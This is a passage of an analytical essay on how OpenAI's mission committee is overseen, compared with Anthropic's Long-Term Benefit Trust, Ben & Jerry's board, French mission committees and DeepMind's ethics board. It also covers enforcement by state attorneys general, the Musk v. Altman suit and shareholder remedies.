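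People who know OpenAI well and have no attachment to it would be harder to find. Of the Foundation's senior recruits, Wojciech Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, Jeff Arnold was an early employee and Anna Makanju ran its global policy work. Their knowledge of the company is useful for making grants, but an analyst with that background would find it awkward to question former colleagues' plans. The committee should therefore recruit at least its analyst from outside OpenAI.

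## How other companies guard a mission

Nine of the eleven directors responsible for OpenAI's mission also direct its business. Other companies have chosen the guardians of their missions differently, and some of those guardians have openly fought with a chief executive or an owner. Useful questions about each arrangement are who appoints the guardians, what they can block, what information they get, whom they report to and who checks them.

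### Anthropic's trust and its special share

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. One of them, its chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Like OpenAI Group, Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its purpose, according to its certificate of incorporation, is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

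Anthropic gave the job of guarding its mission to a body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to ensure they have no financial interest in the company. The trustees, rather than managers or investors, elect their successors.

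The Trust's power comes from Class T shares, which Anthropic created in 2023 for the Trust alone. These shares let the Trust elect and remove certain directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they carry no claim on profits and generally no vote on other shareholder matters. Anthropic phased in the Trust's power over directors, so that the Trust would elect more of them as time passed and the company raised more money. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, quoted the date for the last stage, which is 24 May 2027 or, if sooner, eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion.

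That reader thought the Trust probably had its majority already, because Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024. But Anthropic did not announce that the Trust's appointees made up a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, still answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust elects a majority as promised. The Trust may have caused some of the delay itself. According to the 2024 post, it had not replaced two trustees who had left, or filled an empty seat on the board. One of the two was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

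Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Trust holds a single Class T share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of that vote through Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote. People who bought shares in the listing therefore cannot outvote the Trust or the founders.

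The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, and nothing public suggests that it can stop a product. If it disliked a decision, it could press its four directors to change the decision and replace them if they refused. But those directors do not have to follow the Trust's instructions, because once elected they have the same balancing duty as OpenAI Group's directors. The Trust therefore has more say than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee over who runs the company, but less over whether a particular model is released.

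Less is public about what information the trustees receive. The certificate that AI Lab Watch read in 2024 required Anthropic to give the Trust five days to intervene before a transfer of half or more of the voting power. AI Lab Watch's writer would have preferred a threshold of 2 per cent, but did not know what drawbacks that would have for the company. Anthropic says that the Trust also advises the board and leadership. It could hardly do so without regular briefings, but a briefing is weaker than a right to documents. The trustees also published a commentary in Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report.

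The Trust's hold on the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that independent directors handle nominations. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the nominating and governance committee, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The Trust still decides who fills its own four seats, so the damage is limited. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. They don't work for Anthropic, but neither is known as an AI specialist.

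### Who can overrule the Trust

The Trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected that purpose. The trust agreement therefore gives the power to enforce it to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's stock for long enough. AI Lab Watch at first suspected that this was a loophole. An independent person then explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. AI Lab Watch welcomed the explanation but had not verified it.

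More seriously, stockholders may also be able to change the Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes three ways to change it under the original design. The trustees can agree a change with the board or with the other stockholders, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders can alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic designed this last route as a failsafe, and the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power.

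An earlier AI Lab Watch post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, focused on the failsafe. If stockholders can abolish the Trust when it displeases them, its power might last only until the first serious disagreement. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not judge how likely that was. The post concluded that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

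The same writer later obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware, and it addressed part of the criticism. An amendment that changed the Trust's powers also needed approval from at least 75 per cent of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so any two of the Trust's four directors could block the amendment, provided that Anthropic kept the rule when it went public. But the rule covered only changes to the certificate, and the writer expected most of the stockholders' power to come from the trust agreement, a separate document.

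Anthropic's main reply is that the Trust is an experiment that the company might need to correct. In November 2023, investors and customers asked whether Anthropic could suffer the kind of crisis that followed Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. That answer would reassure investors more than it would reassure people who hoped the Trust could bring about a chief executive's removal.

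Anthropic has a better safeguard against a takeover by its biggest corporate backers. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic gives strategic partners like them Class N shares, which generally have no vote, so they would have little say in an attempt to overrule the Trust.

The more likely challengers are now inside the company. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing prospectus, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Giving the most votes to those who have pledged the most stock is some protection against a revolt for profit, but these employees still work for the founders.

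The founders have more at stake than the trustees do. Each holds more than 240 million shares, some of them as options. At the first day's closing price, reported in Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, each holding was worth between $23 billion and $24 billion. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true of these seven, but they include the executives whom the Trust would have to restrain, and an outside guardian matters most when such people are wrong.

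Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Critics can later quote this promise against the company, but it gives the Trust no new power.

The balance will shift when enough founders have left. Their special share and the employees' Class E shares will then lapse, and the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which normally makes a board harder to replace quickly. Thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic then, but describes it as a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". If he is right about its expertise, the Trust would be better at choosing a competent chief executive than at judging that executive's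 claims about a dangerous model.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School consider the failsafe a strength. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their paper, which compares the only three companies they know of whose mission guardians could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried told Gioino that trustees who can lose their positions will push the company in some direction but "can't go too far". OpenAI's investors have no comparable failsafe. If that made its shares hard to sell at a good price, Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

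Fried was speaking in June 2026, before the prospectus became public, and he described a restraint that investors would exercise. Outside investors seem less likely to exercise it now that the founders hold most of the ordinary votes. His argument is also weak because guardians who back off whenever powerful stockholders object will rarely stop the decisions that matter most. Fried would answer that guardians whom nobody can stop may do even worse, and his main evidence comes from another ice cream company.

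### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the ice cream company was also known for political campaigning. The merger agreement gave Ben & Jerry's its own board, with primary responsibility for the brand's social mission, while Unilever took charge of finance and operations. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them. For about twenty years, any disputes between Unilever and the board stayed private.

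In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The independent directors treated this as a matter of social mission. Unilever could just as reasonably call the choice of a licensee an operational matter, and the merger agreement did not separate the two clearly enough to prevent a dispute.

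The decision was expensive for Unilever. Seven American states sold a total of almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in the company. Its shares fell 8 per cent in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, and Gioino puts the loss in market value at $20 billion to $26 billion. The licence dispute probably caused only part of this loss. In that first week Unilever also warned investors that rising costs would squeeze its profit margin, and in January 2022 the shares dropped again when its bid for GSK's consumer-health business became public.

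In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors by giving the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories. This left the directors worse off than if they had renewed the licence for a few years. They sued in New York, but the judge refused to block the deal during the case, and the two sides settled that December. Fried and Reiter call this kind of outcome the "Ben & Jerry's risk", in which guardians hurt investors and get the opposite of what they wanted.

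Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by suppressing its public statements about Gaza. In March 2025 it accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported its activism. The merger agreement required Unilever to consult the independent board on such decisions. Unilever said that it had "informed" the board, which is much weaker than consulting it. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned that September.

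In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping 19.9 per cent, so the independent directors had to deal with a new owner. Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service, which disqualified the board's chair and two others, and planned to appoint new directors. The directors challenged these plans in court. Magnum replied that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", as quoted in Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

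In March 2026 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity that the brand funds, announced that a court had let it join the suit. It had decided to join after Magnum stopped paying it, though Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation. Whatever the reason for the interruption, a guardian that depends on the owner for funding can run short of money during a dispute.

In the latest ruling, on 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed major portions of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026) reports that Magnum welcomed the decision and describes the plaintiffs as former independent directors. They may still win on the remaining claims, but they no longer hold the board seats from which they were guarding the mission.

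The contract did let the directors take a much larger company to court, and it produced one settlement. The directors may also have influenced many decisions during the quiet twenty years, but nobody has counted these, so Fried and Reiter's verdict of failure rests on the disputes that became public. But when the owner was determined, the contract did not end the Israeli business or save the jobs of a chief executive and the directors. A court took years, while the owner could act in days and controlled the budget throughout.

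The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position than Ben & Jerry's board because it appoints OpenAI Group's directors and has no owner. But like the Ben & Jerry's board's powers, the Safety and Security Committee's approval right was to depend on a contract, which works only if one side is willing to enforce it. Ben & Jerry's independent directors were ready to sue their parent company, whereas most of the Foundation's directors would be suing a company they also direct.

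### France's mission committees

French law gives mission guardians much less power. Under the PACTE law of 22 May 2019, a company may call itself a *société à mission* (a company with a mission) if its articles of association state a purpose and specific social and environmental objectives. The status is optional, but a company that adopts it must set up a mission committee, separate from its board, with at least one employee as a member. A company with fewer than 50 employees may appoint a single person instead.

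The committee's only job is to monitor whether the company is carrying out its mission. Article L. 210-10 of the French Commercial Code lets the committee make any check it thinks useful and obtain any document it needs for that purpose. Every year it presents a report to the shareholders' meeting that approves the accounts.

An independent body must also verify, normally every two years, whether the company is meeting its objectives, and its opinion is attached to the committee's report. If the opinion is negative, a public prosecutor or anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to order the company to stop using the title. This penalty is mild, because a company that had lost interest in its mission might not much mind losing the title unless it advertised it to customers and recruits.

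The system has two weak points. The law lets each company's articles determine who appoints the committee, so managers may have chosen the people who scrutinize them. The verifier also compares the company's results with objectives that the company wrote itself, so a company with easy objectives can pass every inspection. Katz raised the same problem about American charities.

### Danone's change of chief executive

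Danone, the French maker of yoghurt and bottled water, adopted the status in June 2020, with more than 99 per cent of votes cast in favour. It was the first company in the CAC 40, France's main share index, to do so. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, told shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the new mission committee.

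Faber lasted nine more months. Danone's shares had fallen by about a quarter during 2020 and were doing worse than Nestlé's and Unilever's. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, called for new leadership. On 1 March 2021 the board decided to split his two jobs and keep him as chairman, but two weeks later it removed him from both.

The mission committee had no vote on who ran Danone, no power to delay the board's decision, and no legal right to be heard beforehand. If it thought the change of leadership endangered the mission, it could say so in its next annual report, but a new chief executive would already be in charge by then.

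It is not clear that the committee should have wanted to save Faber. Investors complained about Danone's results and about one man holding both top jobs, not about the mission. Faber himself had announced plans in November 2020 to cut up to 2,000 jobs. Danone kept its status as a mission company after he left, and removing the mission from its articles would take a two-thirds vote of shareholders. His dismissal is therefore not proof that the French form failed, because the company replaced its chief executive without dropping its mission.

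Still, choosing a chief executive is a board's most important decision about strategy, and a committee with no part in the choice can only measure its consequences. A veto would go too far, since it could entrench a bad manager who talked well about the mission. A right to advise the board before it appoints or dismisses a chief executive would be more sensible. Ben & Jerry's had roughly that right, and its experience suggests that the agreement should state when the consultation must happen and what information the guardians must receive.

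### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of the board's members or any account of its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often it met.

DeepMind's ethics board may have had great formal power. The magazine 1843, from the publishers of The Economist, reported in 2019 on an agreement that would put any AGI DeepMind built under the board's control. If the report is right, the board had a stronger claim over AGI than the guardians at Anthropic have. But AGI did not exist, and the agreement would not have helped with the products and research that Google controlled in the meantime.

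DeepMind's leaders evidently wanted more protection than this. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had spent years negotiating for greater autonomy. They had proposed an independent legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google rejected the idea, and the talks ended that year. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain.

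The founders probably had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. Afterwards they depended on Google for money and computing power, and outsiders could not press Google to keep a promise whose terms they had never seen. OpenAI's Mission and Strategy Committee has a small advantage because California's attorney general has a written promise of meetings with its members.

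| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | What it sees | To whom it reports | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | No product directly; it elects and removes four of seven directors | Notice of some major actions; the rest is unclear | Advises the board; has commented publicly | Anthropic and long-term stockholders can enforce it; founders and employees together can reportedly overrule it |
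| Ben & Jerry's independent board, before Magnum's changes | Mostly its own members | Acts against the social mission, if a court agrees | Information given to it as the subsidiary's board | No public reporting duty known | The courts; in practice, the owner |
| French mission committee | Whoever the company's articles name | Nothing | Any document it needs | The annual shareholders' meeting | An independent body verifies the company's results, not the committee itself |
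| DeepMind's ethics board | Not public | Reportedly, control of any future AGI | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's Mission and Strategy Committee | Presumably the Foundation's board | Not public | Not public | Presumably the Foundation's board; members also available to California's attorney general | The Foundation's board and the attorneys general |

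## Who can call the committee to account

Paragraph 18 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General gives the Attorney General's office access to the Mission and Strategy Committee. Committee members "will be available to meet with this Office semiannually". Senior members of OpenAI Group will be available quarterly, "and more frequently as needed". OpenAI will work with the office on an agenda before each meeting and give the office "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".

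### What the meetings require

Paragraph 18 requires the committee only to attend meetings with the office, and the requirement is loosely worded. "Available" suggests that the office has to ask for a meeting. "Members" need not mean all of them, so OpenAI could probably send two. The office can meet senior staff more often if it needs to, but it has no right to extra meetings with the committee.

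Paragraph 18 does not require the committee to publish anything, explain a decision or follow the office's advice. The duty to provide information falls on OpenAI as a whole, and no specific documents are required. OpenAI could arguably meet this duty with a presentation written by managers. The agreement is much stricter about major structural changes, where OpenAI must disclose all material facts and the office can demand more. The drafters did not use this stricter wording for the regular meetings.

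The agreement also does not protect the Mission and Strategy Committee from change. Unlike the terms on the Safety and Security Committee, paragraph 18 does not require notice if the committee's authority changes and does not extend to a successor. If the Foundation's board dissolved the committee, the office could object that it had no committee to meet with, but OpenAI could still comply if the board kept the committee and took away its powers.

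The meetings could still be useful. Officials could ask managers about a large partnership in one meeting, then ask committee members in the next whether they had seen it before OpenAI Group signed. Directors who expect that question have a reason to find out about such deals beforehand.

OpenAI has also used the committee to defend its record. In its letter of May 2025, five months before the agreement, OpenAI listed the committee among the "important governance enhancements" it had made since Altman's dismissal. The attorney general relied on what OpenAI told him during his review when he agreed not to object to the restructuring. If the committee had been dormant, he could argue that OpenAI had misled him, but he would have to show that the misstatement was material.

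The public does not know whether the meetings have taken place, although Not For Private Gain presumes they have. Confidentiality may make directors more candid, but the office could confirm the dates and keep the rest confidential.

### Notice, experts and a court

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
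- a change to OpenAI Group's mission;
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, or otherwise materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

This gives the attorney general time to negotiate or go to court, but no power to veto the change. A notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed, so the notice period does not start until OpenAI provides that information. The office may hire experts to review the change, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost.

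The Foundation pays only for reviews of those four changes. If the office wanted an economist to study whether ChatGPT's prices shut out poorer users, it would have to find the money itself. The notice list also leaves out prices, advertising and most partnerships.

Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI consented to this, so it can no longer easily object to a California court hearing them. Its lawyers had earlier reserved several arguments about California's authority over a Delaware charity, including one about the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a corporation was formed usually governs its directors' duties. The court would still apply Delaware law to those duties.

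The agreement also contains a broader promise that the Foundation's board "shall cause the NFP to carry out its charitable purpose". The attorney general could therefore argue that directors who neglected the mission had broken a promise to California as well as breached their general duty. A judge would still have to decide what the purpose required. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, but OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent.

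Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued her own Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025, after a review of more than a year. The Delaware Department of Justice lists largely the same commitments as California, including advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that Delaware has terms on meetings, notice and experts similar to California's. Members of the Mission and Strategy Committee must therefore be available to both attorneys general's offices twice a year. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Jennings or a successor could act even if California's attorney general chose not to.

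### Can the attorney general enforce the mission?

California's attorney general can hold the committee to the mission only if he learns that OpenAI has departed from it, the departure breaches a legal duty, a court can remedy the breach, and he chooses to act.

He should learn of a change to OpenAI's formal structure, because the Foundation must notify him. He could easily miss a gradual change in who can afford the best models, because his information on that would come mostly from managers, committee members whose own work was in question and OpenAI Group's annual mission report. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general not to rely only on OpenAI's account of its compliance, and to require records that the Safety and Security Committee made at the time of important decisions. Similar records from the mission committee would help, since a director can make an account of a decision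 more favorable in the six months between meetings.

Evidence of motive is even harder to get. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's suit against OpenAI, quotes private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017. He and Altman had told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit. In his notes, Brockman wrote that converting OpenAI into a for-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers obtained the notes through the lawsuit, years after Brockman wrote them, and a meeting twice a year would be unlikely to produce similar evidence.

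A departure from the mission may not breach a duty, even if the attorney general discovers it. OpenAI Group's directors can lawfully put profit first in many commercial decisions, and the Foundation has little power over those decisions. The attorney general would need to show that the Foundation's directors had misused or neglected a power they did have. Not For Private Gain suggests that he could intervene if they kept OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee, for commercial reasons, failed to stop a dangerous release.

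The strongest claim against members of the Mission and Strategy Committee would probably be neglect, for example if the board had asked them to review large partnerships and they never reviewed one. If they had studied a partnership and honestly concluded that it helped the mission, a court would probably defer to their judgment, as Delaware's supreme court deferred to directors in *Oberly v. Kirby*. A missed meeting would be much easier to prove, but the attorney general might win little more than an order to hold one.

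A judge can order OpenAI to provide information, can hold up a transaction and, in a serious case, can remove directors, but cannot make a committee exercise good judgment. Lawsuits can also take too long. Musk's took 21 months from filing to verdict, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in the meantime. The 21-day notice gives the attorney general a chance to ask a court to stop a change before it happens. But he might hear about a product launch or an exclusive contract only after customers and partners have come to depend on it.

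His willingness to act is the hardest of the four to judge. The agreement's opening paragraphs credit OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic impact for California. OpenAI also promised to keep both headquarters in the state, as far as its directors' duties allow. An attorney general might hesitate to challenge OpenAI if doing so could put the jobs, economic impact or headquarters at risk, especially over a disputed reading of "benefits all of humanity".

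Both offices also appear to take the mission seriously. During their review, the two attorneys general told OpenAI that its mission required safe deployment and that this would be "enforced by our respective offices", as quoted by Obsolete. After the deal, Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Such statements are easy to make, but both offices had already resisted OpenAI's first restructuring plan. They had more leverage then than they do now, when they would usually have to sue.

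The claim that the attorney general can hold OpenAI to its mission is therefore fairly strong for a sale of the company or a change to its mission. It is weak for pricing and partnerships, where committee members are more likely to face awkward questions than legal action.

### Who else can sue over the charity

A charitable trust is property that someone must use for a charitable purpose. In her January ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained that in California the attorney general, a trustee, the person who created the trust, or someone else with a special interest in it can sue to enforce it, but an ordinary member of the public cannot.

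Before 1964, only the attorney general could bring such a suit in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court extended the right to people such as trustees, partly because leaving all enforcement to one office was impractical. It still excluded the general public, to protect charities from "harassing litigation".

That reasoning suggests that a director of the Foundation could sue if colleagues were abandoning the mission. A dissenting member of the Mission and Strategy Committee would be particularly well placed to do so, because they would have access to board papers that outsiders lack. But few directors would want to sue their own organisation.

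Some donors can sue too. In an earlier California case, a donor had funded a professorship at UCLA on conditions that the university allegedly failed to meet. The court let the donor sue to enforce them. Gonzalez Rogers relied on that case in deciding that Musk could sue over about $38 million he had given OpenAI, even though the money had passed through intermediaries. A gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create a trust that the donor can enforce. Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI denied this, and the judge left the question for trial.

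A private person can also ask the attorney general for relator status, which is permission to sue on the state's behalf. California's attorney general refused Musk's request for it, and OpenAI notified the federal court of the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The refusal is weak evidence that the office was unwilling to enforce OpenAI's mission, because the office was conducting its own review and Musk owned a competitor.

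The rule against lawsuits by members of the public is easy to justify when a charity's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Without it, any rival could present a commercial dispute as a defence of the mission, as OpenAI accused Musk of doing. But the rule also stops people with no commercial motive from suing. The nonprofits and labour leaders who petitioned California in April 2025 could ask the attorney general to act, but they could not sue themselves.

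### What Musk v. Altman decided

Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, alleging that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he funded into a profit-making business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them through its investments. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the restructuring undone.

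OpenAI replied that it remained under a nonprofit's control, that Musk had attached no such promise to his gifts, and that he had wanted to control a for-profit version himself. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, law professors Daniel Hemel and John Coates testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company OpenAI formed in partnership with Microsoft, because it had generated value for the nonprofit.

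The trial lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge could accept or reject their finding. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, they found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for the three counts. Musk had argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least hidden from him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI answered that he had known enough years earlier, since it created the for-profit company in 2019.

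The jury stopped at the first question on its form, which was about timing (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive," and he had a point, because the jury had to decide what Musk knew and when. But Michigan Public (2026) is right that the verdict did not answer the central questions. The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or what the mission allows OpenAI to do for profit.

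The result doesn't establish whether OpenAI departed from its mission. It also doesn't settle whether an attorney general would be too late to sue, because it depended on what Musk himself knew. The judge's January ruling may be more useful to future plaintiffs. She held that OpenAI could not avoid a California enforcement statute merely because its nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware, since its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets were in California. Other courts need not follow a single trial judge's ruling.

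Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn findings of fact. In late July, International Business Times still described the appeal as something Musk had promised. By then xAI, Musk's AI company, had appealed to the same court in a separate case about trade secrets.

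Even a failed lawsuit can help others hold a charity to account. Musk's case put hundreds of pages of private messages and notes into evidence, along with testimony about the 2023 board. Either attorney general could use that material without going to court to get it.

### Shareholders and a stock-market listing

Delaware law lets OpenAI Group's shareholders, but not the public, sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, even though that duty also covers the interests of other people the company affects. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. At the $852 billion valuation that CBS News reported in May, that stake would have been worth about $17 billion.

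Directors have a strong defence even against a shareholder that large. They satisfy the balancing duty if their decision was informed, they had no personal interest in it, and it was not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. The duty also leaves them a wide choice of outcomes. A shareholder who sued because they thought advertising harmed the mission would probably lose if the directors had studied the issue and had no personal interest in the decision.

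The same statute gives members of the public no right to sue, and OpenAI Group's directors owe them no duty merely because they would gain from the mission. This protects a company from lawsuits by everyone its purpose might affect, but the people the mission is meant to benefit must rely on shareholders or public officials to defend it. The Foundation's stake is much larger than 2 per cent, so it could sue OpenAI Group's directors itself. The Mission and Strategy Committee could recommend suing, but nine of the eleven people deciding would be potential defendants.

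If OpenAI Group listed on a stock market, shareholders could bring a balancing claim with a much smaller stake. In a listed public benefit corporation, the threshold is 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many pension funds, wealthy individuals and campaign groups could afford that. The directors would still have a strong defence, and the claim would concern OpenAI Group's decisions, not the work of a Foundation committee. But if the lawsuit got past its early stages, the company could be forced to hand over documents showing whether the committee had seen a deal and what it had advised.

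Press reports in mid-2026 differed on when OpenAI Group might list. In July, Blumberg expected an offering "in the coming months" (*OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*), while Dina reported that the company was considering 2027. A listing alone is not one of the four changes that require notice to California, though the attorney general would almost certainly learn of it anyway.

Listed companies must publish regular financial reports and disclose major risks, which would help an attorney general notice a departure from the mission. Investors could also sue over materially false statements, such as a prospectus claiming that a mission committee reviewed major decisions when it did not. To avoid that liability, OpenAI might describe the committee vaguely or leave it out of the prospectus.

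Shareholders could also use their power against the mission. Not For Private Gain reports that a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. If new shares diluted the Foundation to 20 per cent, five-sixths of the other shares would be enough. Shareholders could therefore punish a director for putting the mission first, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

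A listing could also make an attorney general more cautious, even if it gave him better evidence that OpenAI had departed from its mission. Halting a major release or undoing a transaction might cut the share price. That would hurt ordinary savers and pension funds as well as OpenAI's founders and early investors, so more voters might object.

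## How to tell whether the committee serves the mission

An attorney general who suspected that OpenAI's Mission and Strategy Committee did nothing, or a director who wanted to defend it, would need evidence about whether the committee did its work, whether it changed any decisions, and whether the company's conduct matched its commitments.

### Work, influence and conduct

Evidence of work includes the dates of meetings, who attended, what papers they received and which staff wrote them. It is easy to check but also easy to produce. A committee that met once in two years has almost certainly not protected the mission, but one that met every month may have heard presentations without changing anything. The absence of this evidence is therefore more informative than its presence. In the Blue Bell case, a court held the lack of regular food safety discussion in the board's minutes against the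 directors. When records do exist, their dates matter more than their number. For example, a paper could have affected an OpenAI contract only if it reached the committee before OpenAI signed.

Evidence of influence would be a delay, a refusal, a changed term or a recorded dissent. Kolter's testimony about delayed releases is such evidence for the Safety and Security Committee. It shows that managers had to take the committee into account, but not that the committee was right. A mission committee might hold up a cheap product that would have helped poor users, or oppose a contract because it favoured a member's competitor. A member who dissents and loses the vote has not changed the decision, but a written dissent shows that somebody put the case against the plan to the board, and later readers can check whether the objection was correct.

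Evidence of conduct shows whether the company did what it promised. It matters most to the people the mission is supposed to benefit, and outsiders can often collect it without the company's help. But it is hard to tell from this evidence what the committee contributed. OpenAI might keep a promise because the law required it or because breaking it would be bad for business. A committee might also argue well for a promise, lose, and have no way to stop the company from breaking it.

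People often judge charities by their spending because charities have to report it, but spending can mislead. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it set up its for-profit subsidiary. Much of its work had presumably moved to the subsidiary, so the drop alone doesn't show that the charity had nearly given up. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told the outlet that tax forms were poorly suited to capturing how far OpenAI's activities served its mission. He said an "equally important piece" is whether the product serves humanity as its makers envisioned. A mission committee would exist largely to answer that question.

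### How far evidence should move an opinion

How much a piece of evidence should change an observer's mind depends on how much more often it appears at companies that serve their mission than at companies that do not. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that, of 200 companies with missions like OpenAI's, 100 serve the mission and 100 do not. An observer who knows nothing else about one of these companies should put the chance that it serves its mission at 50 per cent. Suppose also that 95 of the companies that serve their mission publish a favourable report about themselves, and that 85 of the others do too, because almost any company can find something good to write. Of the 180 companies with favourable reports, 95 serve their mission, so reading one of these reports should raise the observer's estimate only to about 53 per cent.

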